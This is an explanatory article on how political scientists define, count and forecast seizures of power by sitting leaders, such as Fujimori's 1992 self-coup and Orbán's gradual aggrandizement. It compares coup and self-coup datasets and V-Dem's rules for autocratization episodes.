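# Forecasting seizures of power by leaders already in office

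## Coups, self-coups and gradual power grabs: the basic distinctions

A head of government can take more power than the law allows, either suddenly or gradually. Political scientists call a sudden seizure, such as closing the legislature or suspending the constitution, a self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish. When a leader takes power over years by filling the courts with allies, rewriting the election rules and squeezing the press, academics usually call it executive aggrandizement. In an ordinary coup, by contrast, soldiers or other members of the state elite try to throw the leader out. Most forecasting of seizures of power has concerned ordinary coups. Forecasting of power grabs by sitting leaders is patchier, and forecasters must first decide what to count as one.

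### Peru in 1992 and Hungary after 2010

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in July 1990 without a majority in either house of Congress, and he governed largely by decree. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994), Congress gave him special legislative powers for 150 days in June 1991. Just before the powers expired in November, he issued many decrees, some of which expanded the military's role. Within weeks, Congress passed a bill to repeal or amend a number of the decrees.

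On the evening of 5 April 1992, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, announced that he was dissolving Congress, reorganising the courts and suspending any articles of the constitution that did not fit his government's objectives. Troops occupied Congress, the Palace of Justice and media offices. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's President Suspends Constitution and Congress*, the cabinet would make the laws until voters approved a new kind of legislature in a plebiscite. The heads of both chambers were placed under house arrest, and the next day the armed forces publicly backed the president. Voters later elected a new Congress with a pro-Fujimori majority, which wrote the constitution of 1993.

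Coups, self-coups and gradual power grabs differ in who acts, how fast, and whether they break the law. In Peru, the sitting president, Alberto Fujimori, dissolved Congress in one evening with the army's support. This was illegal. Human Rights Watch (1993) described the dissolution as a violation of Peru's constitution, and Fujimori himself had announced that he was suspending parts of it.

The same questions are harder to answer clearly for Hungary. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010 and stayed for sixteen years. They held two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution, for fourteen of those years, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). They passed a new constitution in 2011. They also changed hundreds of other laws, according to Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives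 historiques de 2026 en Hongrie* (2026), and Orbán claimed the voters' mandate for all of it. New rules forced hundreds of judges to retire. Businessmen close to the government bought up news outlets until the party controlled about 80 percent of the media market's resources, by Reporters Without Borders' estimate. From 2022 Orbán often governed by decree under a state of emergency, which he justified by the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

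In those sixteen years, no single illegal act ended Hungary's old order the way Fujimori's self-coup of 5 April 1992 did in Peru. The elected prime minister acted together with his party in parliament, and they mostly followed legal procedure. The exceptions included the rules on judges' retirement, which the European Union found to breach its law and Hungary's own Constitutional Court partly struck down.

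### Five terms

The two cases, and a few others, separate five terms that writers on the subject often run together.

| Term | Who acts | Against what | Pace and legality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Soldiers or other members of the state elite | The sitting executive | Sudden and illegal | Honduras, 2009 |
| Self-coup (*autogolpe*) | The sitting leader | The other institutions of the state | Sudden and illegal | Peru, 1992 |
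| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader | Checks on the executive | Gradual, often through laws, appointments and referendums | Hungary, from 2010 |
| Incumbent takeover | Any sitting leader, elected or not | Limits on the leader's power | Fast or slow | Peru and Hungary, and also China under Xi Jinping |
| Autocratization | Anyone | The country's level of democracy | A substantial and sustained fall, at any speed | Sudan after the coup of 1989 |

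The definition of a coup is the most settled of the five. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier studies and arrived at three tests: the perpetrators must belong to the state, though they need not be soldiers; they must be trying to unseat the chief executive; and the attempt must be illegal and out in the open, which rules out plots and rumours. The attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell's data page still gave this definition in August 2026.

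A self-coup passes the first and third tests but fails the second, because the leader attacks congress or the courts and stays in office. Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019), in *Coup with Adjectives*, point out that it therefore counts as a coup only if a coup is an attack on the regime, meaning all the institutions that share power, rather than on the current government. They also dislike the word, because it suggests that the leader harms himself when in fact he harms everybody else. In the seventeenth century, a *coup d'état* was an exceptional, illegal act by a prince to restore order, which is closer to a self-coup than the modern meaning of coup is. The term self-coup caught on with Fujimori, and some definitions seem tailored to him. Marsteintredet and Malamud cite one by the political scientist Maxwell Cameron that requires a president to close the courts and the legislature, suspend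 the constitution, and rule by decree until a referendum and new legislative elections.

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) gave the slow method its name, executive aggrandizement, and listed it among six ways in which people holding state power weaken a democracy. Three of the six had become rarer since the Cold War: the open-ended coup, the "executive coup" (Bermeo's term for a self-coup by a freely elected leader) and blatant fraud on election day. The other three had persisted or grown. The first is the promissory coup, whose leaders claim to be defending democracy and promise early elections. By Bermeo's count, such coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. The second is the manipulation of elections well before polling day, for instance by keeping rivals off the ballot. The third is executive aggrandizement. Its defining feature for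 Bermeo is that each change is made through some vote or a legal decree by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's will.

Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was her leading example. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law allowed the justice minister to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months the authorities had removed more than three thousand judges.

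### Where the categories overlap

Bermeo classifies the closing of Ecuador's Congress as aggrandizement, although closing a legislature looks like the clearest sign of a self-coup. In 2007, 82 percent of voters approved President Rafael Correa's proposal to elect a constitutional assembly. Correa then persuaded the new assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and legislate in its place. Ecuador's Congress ended up in much the same position as Peru's, so a researcher who cared more about what happened to the legislature than about the referendum could reasonably put the two cases together.

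Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, distinguishes self-coups from other power grabs by whether the move was sudden, whether it was illegal and whether the incumbent took a direct part. By these criteria, Peru qualifies but Hungary does not. Goldsmith counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and lists another 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria. The large number of near misses suggests that the boundary of the category is unclear.

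Researchers also define "incumbent takeover" differently. Goldsmith uses the term for slow, half-legal power grabs and says that self-coups overlap with them. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use it for every expansion of power by a leader in office, in democracies and autocracies alike, and the table above follows their usage. They give two reasons for this broad definition. Leaders use similar methods in both kinds of regime, such as closing parliament and dodging term limits, and a long takeover may move a country from one type of regime to another, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. A study limited to democracies would therefore cover only part of Chávez's takeover.

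The legal form of a change also does not show whether it counts as aggrandizement. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Orbán and won two thirds of the seats. Magyar's government has begun work on a new constitution, as Orbán's did with the same kind of majority. According to Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026), Magyar wants to make it harder for each new two-thirds majority to amend the text, which would constrain him too. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports broad support for undoing the Orbán years, along with analysts' warnings of a backlash. The definition depends on whether the changes loosen or tighten the limits on the executive, and a government's supporters and opponents will seldom agree on that while the changes are happening.

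Autocratization means a move toward autocracy, so applying the term doesn't require agreement about anyone's intentions. It covers both the 1989 coup in Sudan, which replaced an electoral autocracy with a far harsher dictatorship, and the decline in Hungary. Democratic breakdown occurs when a democracy declines so far that it no longer meets the minimum conditions for being one. A takeover doesn't have to cause either. China, for example, is already so closed that its democracy score has little room to fall, however much more power Xi Jinping gains.

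### V-Dem and its two measures

The most important measurements of a country's level of democracy for this topic come from the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, which scores about 180 countries for every year back to 1900. Specialists on each country answer questions about how its institutions work in practice, regardless of what is written in the constitution, and the project combines their answers into indices. The scores therefore rest largely on judgement, which has led to a dispute.

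V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) scores countries from 0 to 1 on the political scientist Robert Dahl's requirements for electoral democracy: elected officials, free and fair elections, votes for all adults, freedom of association, and freedom of expression with more than one source of information. Because the scale is continuous, it can show small losses. In V-Dem's data up to 2017, Hungary's score fell by 0.11 from 2006 onwards in a series of modest declines, the kind of sequence that V-Dem researchers group into a single "episode".

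Regimes of the World (RoW) sorts the same countries into four categories. A closed autocracy holds no real multiparty elections for its rulers; an electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free and fair; an electoral democracy holds free and fair elections and reaches a minimum level on the EDI; a liberal democracy adds the rule of law and firm limits on the executive. V-Dem's own forecasts predict adverse regime transitions, its term for a drop to a lower category from one year to the next. A large fall in a country's EDI score may not change its category, while a small fall can if the country is near a boundary.

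### The vocabulary of forecasting

A forecast needs to specify an event and a deadline, as in "a self-coup in Peru before the end of next year" rather than "Peru is unstable." People also need to agree on what a self-coup is.

The forecaster next needs the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all countries in a period of that length. Goldsmith counts 147 self-coups over 73 years, or about two a year. Assuming 150 countries, the average country has a little over a 1% chance of a self-coup in a given year, and about a 6.5% chance over five years if the risk stays constant. The risk may well change over time. Bermeo, using a narrower definition confined to democracies, found five self-coups in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, from 2000 to 2013. Extrapolating from the 1990s would have predicted about seven for that later period. Extrapolating from the low rate would have been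 unreliable too, as later attempts in Tunisia, Peru and South Korea show.

To do better than the base rate, a model uses predictors, also called covariates. These are measured features of a country or its leader, such as income, the age of the democracy, or whether the president's party controls the legislature. With enough predictors, a model can fit almost any set of past events, including patterns that arose by chance. The important test is therefore out of sample, meaning that the modeller builds the model on one set of cases, such as those up to 2005, and checks it on cases not used to build it.

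The share of correct predictions is a poor way to score forecasts of rare events. Suppose that 150 countries over ten years, or 1,500 country-years, contain 20 self-coups. A model that never predicts a self-coup is right in 1,480 of the 1,500 cases, or nearly 99 percent, but it is useless. Suppose another model issues 100 warnings and 10 of them come true. Its precision, the share of warnings that come true, is 10 percent. Its recall, the share of self-coups that it warned of, is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. Despite the 90 false alarms, a self-coup was more than seven times as likely in a country-year with a warning as in one picked at random.

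A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance happen. Someone who gave every country the base rate every year would be calibrated as long as the rate held, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which countries to watch. Useful forecasts also have to give different countries different probabilities.

### What coup models leave out

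Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups after pooling and checking events from fourteen sources. Their example is the Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm, who took office lawfully in 1962 and then tried to seize powers beyond the constitution. They excluded the case because the leader himself made the attempt. This is sensible for a study of coups, but a list built this way records no event in Peru in April 1992, the month of Fujimori's self-coup. A model trained on it would therefore associate Peru's circumstances at the time with low risk.

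Some predictors of coups may have the opposite effect on self-coups. An army loyal to the president should make a coup less likely, but Fujimori could close Congress because the army supported him. The officers also had their own reasons to support him. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, the opposition bloc in Congress had been stalling decrees that would have strengthened the armed forces. A coup model would include soldiers' grievances against the president, but these officers' grievance was against Congress.

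Some AI researchers expect advanced AI to favour seizures of power by leaders already in office. They argue that a leader who can use machines to do the work of soldiers, police and officials needs the cooperation of fewer people. If they are right, even a forecasting model trained on past seizures of this kind would underestimate the risk, because every leader in its data depended on human cooperation.

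The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, for example, labels self-coups separately in its coup data, so a modeller can choose to predict them. Executive aggrandizement is harder to include in such data. Bermeo observed that slow slides towards authoritarianism often lack the "bright spark" that sets off resistance, and without one, a modeller has no obvious day, or even year, to record as the event.

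## What the coup and self-coup datasets count

Researchers have compiled at least eight datasets that a forecaster might search for past cases of sitting leaders seizing power. Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress in April 1992 fits the rules of most of them. It does not count under Powell and Thyne's rules, and another dataset first includes Peru in 1993, when a new constitution let Fujimori run again.

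### Datasets that start from the ousted leader

Powell and Thyne count only attempts against the sitting executive. They took 1,259 alleged coups between 1950 and 2006 from fourteen earlier studies, checked them against press archives and rejected roughly 810. Of these, 52 were self-coups, about 6 percent. Others had left no trace in the record or turned out to be rumours, rebel offensives or street protests. With seven new cases from news searches up to 2010, the final list has 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

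Only one of the fourteen earlier definitions, from a study of nineteen countries, names the executive as a possible perpetrator. The other compilers probably allowed self-coups through loose wording, since phrases such as "organized factions" or "forced changes" can cover actions by a president as well as by military officers.

The victim rule also excludes attacks on a legislature by people other than the leader. In December 1964 South Vietnam's generals dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they left President Phan Khac Suu in office, so Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup. They advise anyone who wants data on seizures of power by executives to use Polity IV, a dataset that describes countries' political institutions year by year.

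Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, define coups similarly but record self-coups separately. Their data, published by the Center for Systemic Peace, cover countries with more than 500,000 people. They count a coup as successful only if the new executive holds authority for at least a month, whereas Powell and Thyne require a week. Their yearly file also has a marker for "auto-coups", which it groups with events that the compilers do not consider coups. The marker applies when a ruling executive, usually an elected one, subverts the constitutional order and imposes an autocratic regime. It would therefore be zero for an attempt that collapses overnight, and probably also for a dictator's closure of a parliament that had no power.

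The Marshalls' codebook can still include failed power grabs under other headings. In October 2014 Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years, pushed for a vote in the National Assembly to remove term limits. Protesters stormed the building on the day of the vote, and he resigned three days later. The codebook lists this as the resignation of an executive who had lost authority. It uses the same heading for the fall of Ecuador's president Lucio Gutiérrez in 2005, after protests against his attempts to control the judiciary. A modeller who used these entries would learn why leaders lose office, although both cases began with a leader seeking more power.

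The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts the widest range of events. Version 2.2.2, from February 2026, holds 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies stopped before any action began. It also counts self-coups as coups, because its definition covers efforts to displace the highest authority in any branch of government, including a legislature or a supreme court. The perpetrators may come from outside the state.

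According to the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), an event must pass five tests to be counted. Someone must have initiated it, the target must have real control over national policy, the threat to the target's power must be credible, the means must be illegal or irregular, and the effort must be organised. The event is an auto-coup if the chief executive used such means to assume extraordinary powers, take over another branch's powers or make that branch powerless. The project's headline totals do not separate auto-coups from other coup events, so the figure of 1,161 includes both threats to leaders and threats from them.

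The storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 shows how long the coding can take. Two days afterwards, the Center's researchers could not tell whether the attackers had organised in advance, or whether they wanted to change who governed rather than just disrupt Congress. By 27 January they had enough evidence on both points to call it an attempted coup. In December 2022, after witnesses had testified to a committee of the House of Representatives, they classed it both as an attempted auto-coup, because of President Trump's part in it, and as an attempted "dissident coup" by some of those who stormed the building. A forecaster who had put a probability on a self-coup attempt in the United States would have had to wait almost two years to score the forecast against this dataset.

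The record of past events also changes. The project held 975 events in December 2022 and grew by 186 in a little over three years. The Cline Center took 66 of the additions from Powell and Thyne's discarded cases and another 47 from Colpus, a rival dataset. Conspiracies account for half of the net growth. Most of the growth came from researchers rereading one another's lists, but a modeller who compared the two versions could easily mistake it for a rise in political instability.

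*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduces Colpus, a dataset built to record who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. It separates coups that only replace the leader from coups that change the regime, a useful distinction for ordinary coups. John Chin and Joseph Wright have since built a separate list of self-coups.

The Historical Regimes Data, which go back to 1789, use a different unit, the political regime, meaning the rules by which a country chooses its rulers and keeps them in power. They code how each regime ended, and a self-coup is one of the possible endings. A self-coup that fails, or that succeeds without ending the regime, therefore does not appear as one.

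### Datasets that start from the leader in office

Goldsmith built his list of 147 self-coups from eight existing datasets and his own research. For each event he records the perpetrators, the targets, the methods and a "flashpoint date". Forecasters need the date so that they can measure their predictors before the event.

Chin and Wright's self-coup list, described in Asia Times in December 2024, had 46 cases since 1945, all by democratically elected leaders. A case counts if the leader took or sponsored a concrete, observable and illegal action against other people in the regime to stay in office longer or gain power. Over half of the attempts targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40 percent targeted an election or its winner. Only a quarter involved a declaration of emergency. About one leader in five suspended or annulled the constitution, as happened in Peru, so a forecaster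 who watched only for that would miss most of the cases.

An incumbent takeover, as Baturo and Tolstrup define it, does not have to be sudden or illegal. According to Zhu's *Autocoups Redefined* (2024), they combined eleven earlier datasets into one with 279 cases from 1913 to 2019.

Zhu uses "autocoup" in a narrower sense, distinct from the Cline Center's "auto-coup", to mean the extension of a leader's time in office beyond the original mandate. He reasons that because a coup ends a leader's tenure, its opposite should prolong one. On this view, a president who weakens Congress but leaves office when his term expires has not done anything comparable to a coup. Zhu adds that a change in tenure is easy to observe, whereas researchers will argue about whether a leader's powers have become "broader". He also thinks it irrational for a leader to strengthen an office only to hand it to someone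 else.

That last argument is weak because a president may close a hostile legislature for reasons unrelated to his successor's powers, such as pushing through an economic programme, stopping an investigation or winning a war. Zhu's point about measurement is better. Applying it, he counted 110 events in 73 countries from 1945 to 2023, and his thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, extends the list to 2024.

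The most common method on Zhu's list is a change that allows a leader to stand again, with 46 cases. Removing term limits altogether accounts for 14 cases, and delaying elections and declaring a leader for life account for 9 each. He also counts elections that the incumbent wins with more than 90 percent of the vote, and handovers to a figurehead, such as Vladimir Putin's to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008. Few people would call the Russian handover a self-coup, because it was meant to avoid breaking the term limit and did so.

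### How far the lists agree

Coup datasets differ even on ordinary coups. When Powell and Thyne checked their 1,259 alleged coups, two or more sources gave the same exact date and outcome for only 377. This was partly because, for 139 events, they could not tell which coup a source referred to. The source gave only a year or a month, and the country had seen several attempts.

For incumbents, the clearest figure on agreement between datasets comes from Zhu, who found 95 of his 110 events (86 percent) in Baturo and Tolstrup's candidate data. Those 95 events equal only about a third of Baturo and Tolstrup's 279. Most of the rest are missing from Zhu's data because the leader gained power without trying to stay longer, and the cases before 1945 fall outside his period. Goldsmith reports significant discrepancies among the sources he drew on.

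Overlap of this kind is weak evidence that two teams independently reached the same judgement. Zhu started from Baturo and Tolstrup's data, which in turn started from eleven older datasets. Powell and Thyne began with an earlier edition of the Marshalls' list, and the Marshalls later checked theirs against Powell and Thyne's. The Cline Center's first version also drew on the Marshalls' list. An event that one compiler overlooked in the 1970s may therefore be missing from several modern lists.

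Researchers disagree most sharply about whether to count extensions made by legal means. In 2017 Bolivia's courts approved a change that let President Evo Morales run again, and Chin and Wright exclude the case because the procedure was constitutional. Zhu's formal definition requires "unconstitutional means", but when he codes cases he counts every extension, however lawful it looks. He argues that a legitimate rule change would apply only to the successors of the leader who made it.

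Chin and Wright's rule relies on the courts, and a president who has already filled them with allies will get the approval he needs. Zhu's rule avoids this problem by ignoring the courts, but it groups very different leaders together. His examples from Latin America include Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who left after his second term, and Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua, who has held the presidency since 2007 and whose allies abolished term limits in 2014. A model that predicts Zhu's autocoups therefore treats these two outcomes as the same.

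The definitions also differ in whether they describe an act or its result, which affects whether failed attempts count. Baturo and Tolstrup's definition requires a reduction in the limits on the leader, which suggests that it excludes them. But Zhu's list contains 23 failed attempts and only 15 events from outside Baturo and Tolstrup's data, so at least eight of the failures must have come from their candidate file, even though these don't quite fit the definition.

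Self-coups succeed 79 percent of the time in Zhu's data and more than 80 percent in Chin and Wright's, compared with about half the time for ordinary coups. Incumbents do have advantages, but these rates may overstate them, because a president who sounds out the generals, is refused and drops the plan leaves nothing for a researcher to code. Governments have a motive to publicise or even invent plots against themselves, whereas leaders don't announce their own abandoned self-coups. Zhu's table also lists 14 successes in 14 attempts to remove term limits, even though Compaoré tried to remove them and lost office. His case must be either coded under another method or missing.

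A small change in how failed coups are coded can remove a case from a modeller's data. The Cline Center first classified a December 2022 event in Brazil as an attempted coup, then reclassified it as a conspiracy. Modellers who train on attempts but not conspiracies lose the event when they update the dataset.

The lists also differ in how they treat slow processes, but this difference is less visible because a slow process can still have a single date. When an extension happens in stages, Zhu dates it by a significant event, such as a legislative vote or a successful referendum. Goldsmith would exclude many of these cases because they aren't sudden enough.

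Lists that include the same country and year may record different acts. In the American case, the Cline Center codes the assault on the Capitol, Chin and Wright code Trump's pressure on local officials and on Vice President Mike Pence, and Zhu codes his refusal to accept the election result. These acts stretched over two months, so in a model that used monthly data, the date of the self-coup attempt would depend on the list.

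### Three cases under each rule

Three cases show how these rules work in practice. The first is Fujimori's closure of Congress on 5 April 1992. In the second, which is hypothetical, a president near the end of his last permitted term calls a lawful referendum on term limits, wins it and runs again. In the third, an elected president illegally declares emergency rule and sends soldiers to the legislature, but withdraws the order within hours after legislators vote it down. South Korea's martial law of December 2024, which Chin and Wright count as a self-coup attempt, followed roughly this course.

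The table applies each dataset's published rule to the three cases. It also gives the number of events per 100 country-years, again using a round figure of 150 countries.

| Dataset | Years | Events | Per 100 country-years | Peru, April 1992 | Term limits lifted by referendum | Failed emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 coup attempts | 5.0 | No | No | No |
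| Marshall and Marshall | 1946–2015 | Yearly marker for auto-coups | – | Yes, but not as a coup | Only if an autocracy results | No |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161, or 880 without conspiracies | 9.6, or 7.2 | Yes, as an auto-coup | No | Yes, as an attempted auto-coup |
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | 46 self-coups by elected leaders | 0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Historical Regimes Data | From 1789 | Regimes and how they ended | – | Yes, if the regime ended | No | No |
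| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | 147 self-coups | 1.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1913–2019 | 279 incumbent takeovers | 1.7 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Zhu | 1945–2023 | 110 term extensions | 0.9 | No, but the 1993 constitution counts | Yes | Only if meant to prolong the term |

Peru is the easiest of the three cases, though Zhu's list still causes problems for modellers. Fujimori had no majority in Congress in early 1992, but his supporters controlled the legislature by the time the 1993 constitution allowed him to run again. A model based on conditions just before the event would therefore treat a hostile legislature as a warning sign if it used Goldsmith's date, and a friendly one if it used Zhu's. Both could be correct, since a president may feel driven to close a Congress full of opponents but needs allies to rewrite a constitution. Pooling the lists would blur the difference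 between these two acts.

The lists differ on the referendum almost entirely because they treat legality differently. The answers would change if the president had no authority to call the vote, because that illegal step might then meet the definitions used by Chin and Wright, Goldsmith or the Cline Center. Real disputes about term limits are often about whether the president has that authority.

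A failed emergency appears in datasets that list acts but not in those that list results. A forecaster who wants to know whether a president will try to seize power needs the failures. One who only wants to know whether a democracy will survive could do without them, but would then learn little about why some attempts collapse.

The base rate depends on the rule for what counts as an event. At Zhu's rate, a country has about a 9 percent chance of at least one event in ten years. Goldsmith's rate gives nearly 13 percent and Baturo and Tolstrup's about 16 percent. Adding Goldsmith's 90 near misses to his list raises his figure to almost 20 percent. These calculations assume that the risk is the same everywhere and that events are independent. Baturo and Tolstrup's rate is also too low, because there were far fewer than 150 independent countries in 1913. The Powell and Thyne rate, which excludes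 self-coups, is several times higher than any of these.

Chin and Wright's rate in the table is low because they count only self-coups by elected leaders, while the denominator includes dictatorships. Zhu's data contain 5,303 country-years of democracy since 1950, and dividing the 46 self-coups by that total gives about 0.9 per 100 country-years.

Self-coups appear to be more frequent in autocracies than in democracies. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* estimates that there were 148 attempts from 1946 to early 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Using the country-years in Zhu's data, that is about 1.8 attempts per 100 country-years in autocracies and 0.7 in democracies. These rates are rough, because the count is second-hand and the two sources may classify democracies and autocracies differently. They do suggest that a single worldwide rate will be too high for an average democracy and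 too low for an average dictatorship.

According to Chin and Wright, a third of the self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 took place in the decade before their article. That is about 15 attempts, roughly three and a half times the yearly pace of the preceding decades. The increase may come partly from the larger number of democracies and partly from better reporting of recent events, especially failed attempts. If even half of the increase is real, a forecaster who averages over the whole period since 1946 will start with too low a rate.

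## How V-Dem's data turn falling democracy scores into episodes

V-Dem's researchers start from yearly scores, so they don't have to pick a date for a gradual takeover. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2023) introduces the ERT dataset, which uses a few fixed rules to find long falls and long rises in each country's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI). The long falls are called autocratization episodes.

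V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset is designed to fix faults in two older methods. Some researchers predicted the year in which a democracy became an autocracy, and so treated all earlier years as ordinary years of democracy. Others predicted yearly changes in a democracy score, which assumes that a change of 0.05 means the same in Denmark, which scored 0.90 in 2019, as in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02. In Turkey, the ERT rules put the breakdown of democracy in 2014 but begin the episode in 2007, so a modeller can study the seven years of decline before the breakdown.

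### The rules, applied to an invented country

An autocratization episode can begin in any year in which the EDI falls by at least 0.01. It counts only if the score falls by at least 0.10 in total. Until then it is a possible episode, and most small dips never reach that threshold.

An episode continues until the score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, rises by a cumulative 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01. According to the *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020), five years is the usual length of an electoral cycle. The researchers use the same rules with the signs reversed to find long rises.

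Suppose a country scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.69 in five successive years.

| Year | EDI | Change | Total change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | – | – | The year before the episode |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.02 | A possible episode opens |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.03 | −0.05 | Still only possible |
| 4 | 0.73 | −0.02 | −0.07 | Still only possible |
| 5 | 0.69 | −0.04 | −0.11 | The rules confirm an episode that began in year 2 |

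The onset is year 2, but nobody applying the rules could have known that until the score for year 5 came out. If the score had stopped falling at 0.71, the total loss would have been 0.09 and there would be no episode. Czechia's EDI fell from 0.905 to 0.805 between 2009 and 2021, and the decline very narrowly missed counting as an episode.

The invented episode stays open if the score rises by only 0.01 in year 6, to 0.70, but closes if it rises by 0.03, to 0.72. It also closes if the score stays at 0.69 for five years. In both cases the episode's last year is year 5, the last year with a fall of at least 0.01. The cumulative rule rarely matters. In the 2020 edition it ended no episodes, because a one-year rise of 0.03 had always come first.

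A decline can be very slow, as long as the score falls by 0.01 at least every five years. In principle, a country could take more than forty years to lose the required 0.10.

Users can change all five numbers in *get_eps*, the V-Dem Institute's R function, and the choice affects the results considerably. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell tried several alternatives on data up to 2022, for which the standard settings give 92 episodes in democracies. Raising the opening fall from 0.01 to 0.05 gave 66 episodes, 43 of which lasted a single year. With that change, Erdoğan's Turkey counted as autocratizing only in 2008 and Chávez's Venezuela only from 1999 to 2000. Both were classified as democracies that had survived, because their breakdowns happened after the shortened episodes ended.

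Lowering the required total fall from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the number of episodes from 92 to 136. V-Dem publishes a range of plausible values around each score because its experts disagree, and in 80 of the 136 episodes the range at the end still overlapped with the range before the start. Under the standard settings, this was true of only 12 of the 92. The 0.10 threshold therefore keeps out noise, as its designers intended, but it also excludes declines that leaders abandoned or that someone stopped early.

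### How episodes end

The rules so far use only the EDI. To record an outcome, the researchers use V-Dem's four regime categories, called Regimes of the World (RoW), and check whether a country that began as a democracy stayed one.

A breakdown can happen in three ways. The country may drop straight to closed autocracy, which counts as a breakdown immediately. It may drop to electoral autocracy and then hold a national election while still in that category. Or it may stay an electoral autocracy for five years without holding one. The waiting period keeps a one-year drop caused by measurement error from being counted as a breakdown. If the country returns to democracy before meeting any of these conditions, the outcome is a preempted breakdown.

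The other two outcomes apply to countries that never stop being democracies. In a diminished democracy, the score settles at its new, lower level for five years. In an averted regression, it recovers. The recovery can be small. The invented country above would qualify in year 6 by rising from 0.69 to 0.72, still 0.08 below where it started.

Maerz and colleagues found 253 autocratization episodes between 1900 and 2019. Of these, 157 took place in countries that were already autocracies. The other 96 began in democracies and ended as follows.

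| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Democratic breakdown | 65 |
| Averted regression | 14 |
| Preempted breakdown | 5 |
| Diminished democracy | 0 |
| Unknown | 12 |

Eleven of the twelve episodes with unknown outcomes were still under way in 2019. The twelfth is Austria, where the German occupation of 1938 interrupted the data. Of the 84 episodes with known outcomes, 65 (77 percent) ended in breakdown. In 51 of those 65, the score kept falling afterward.

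The row for diminished democracy is empty partly because of the rules. To be placed there, a country must go five years without its score rising by 0.03 or falling by 0.01, and few countries that have just lost a tenth of the scale are that steady. The 77 percent is the chance of breakdown for democracies that have already lost 0.10, so a forecaster should expect a lower chance for a democracy that has lost 0.03.

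Other datasets often show no breakdown during the episodes that ERT counts as breakdowns. Polity IV, with democracy defined as a score of at least 6, shows one during 30 of these 65 episodes. A widely used yes-or-no measure of democracy by Boix, Miller and Rosato shows one during 26.

The counts also change between releases, because V-Dem adds experts and recalculates the whole series every year. Using the release that runs to 2022, Williamson and colleagues again count 65 breakdowns, but only 10 survivors instead of 19, so 87 percent of finished episodes ended in breakdown. The start of India's current decline also changes, from 2002 in the data used by Maerz and colleagues to 2000 in the release used by Williamson and colleagues and 2009 in the 2026 edition. Anyone who trains a model on ERT should keep a copy of the version used, because later releases may change the cases the model is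 scored against.

### U-turns and the figures for 2025

ERT's outcome codes distinguish averted regressions from breakdowns, but they don't show that some countries recover after a breakdown. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and four co-authors, captures these recoveries by joining episodes together. If a long rise begins within five years of the end of a long fall, the pair is a U-turn. A rise followed by a fall within five years is a Bell-turn.

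*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists ten U-turns in progress. In Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland, democracy began to recover without breaking down. In Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia, it broke down but was quickly restored. Benin has improved a little without regaining democracy, and Thailand was an autocracy throughout.

V-Dem's data can show a U-turn in a country where democracy has not recovered in the ordinary sense. Tunisia had a U-turn after President Kais Saied's self-coup of 2021 because the EDI rose when elections resumed. Nord and colleagues call this U-turn "technical" because the elections were designed to legitimise Saied's rule and most parties boycotted them. Zambia is declining again and has returned to electoral autocracy, but it still counts as a U-turn because it has not yet held the national election that would confirm a second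 breakdown.

Hungary's episode may be the next to close. It was still open at the end of 2025, with the breakdown dated to 2018. Under the rules, it will close if Hungary's EDI for 2026, the year Orbán lost office, is at least 0.03 higher than for 2025. The outcome will remain a breakdown whatever happens afterwards, but a sustained rise would make the whole sequence a U-turn.

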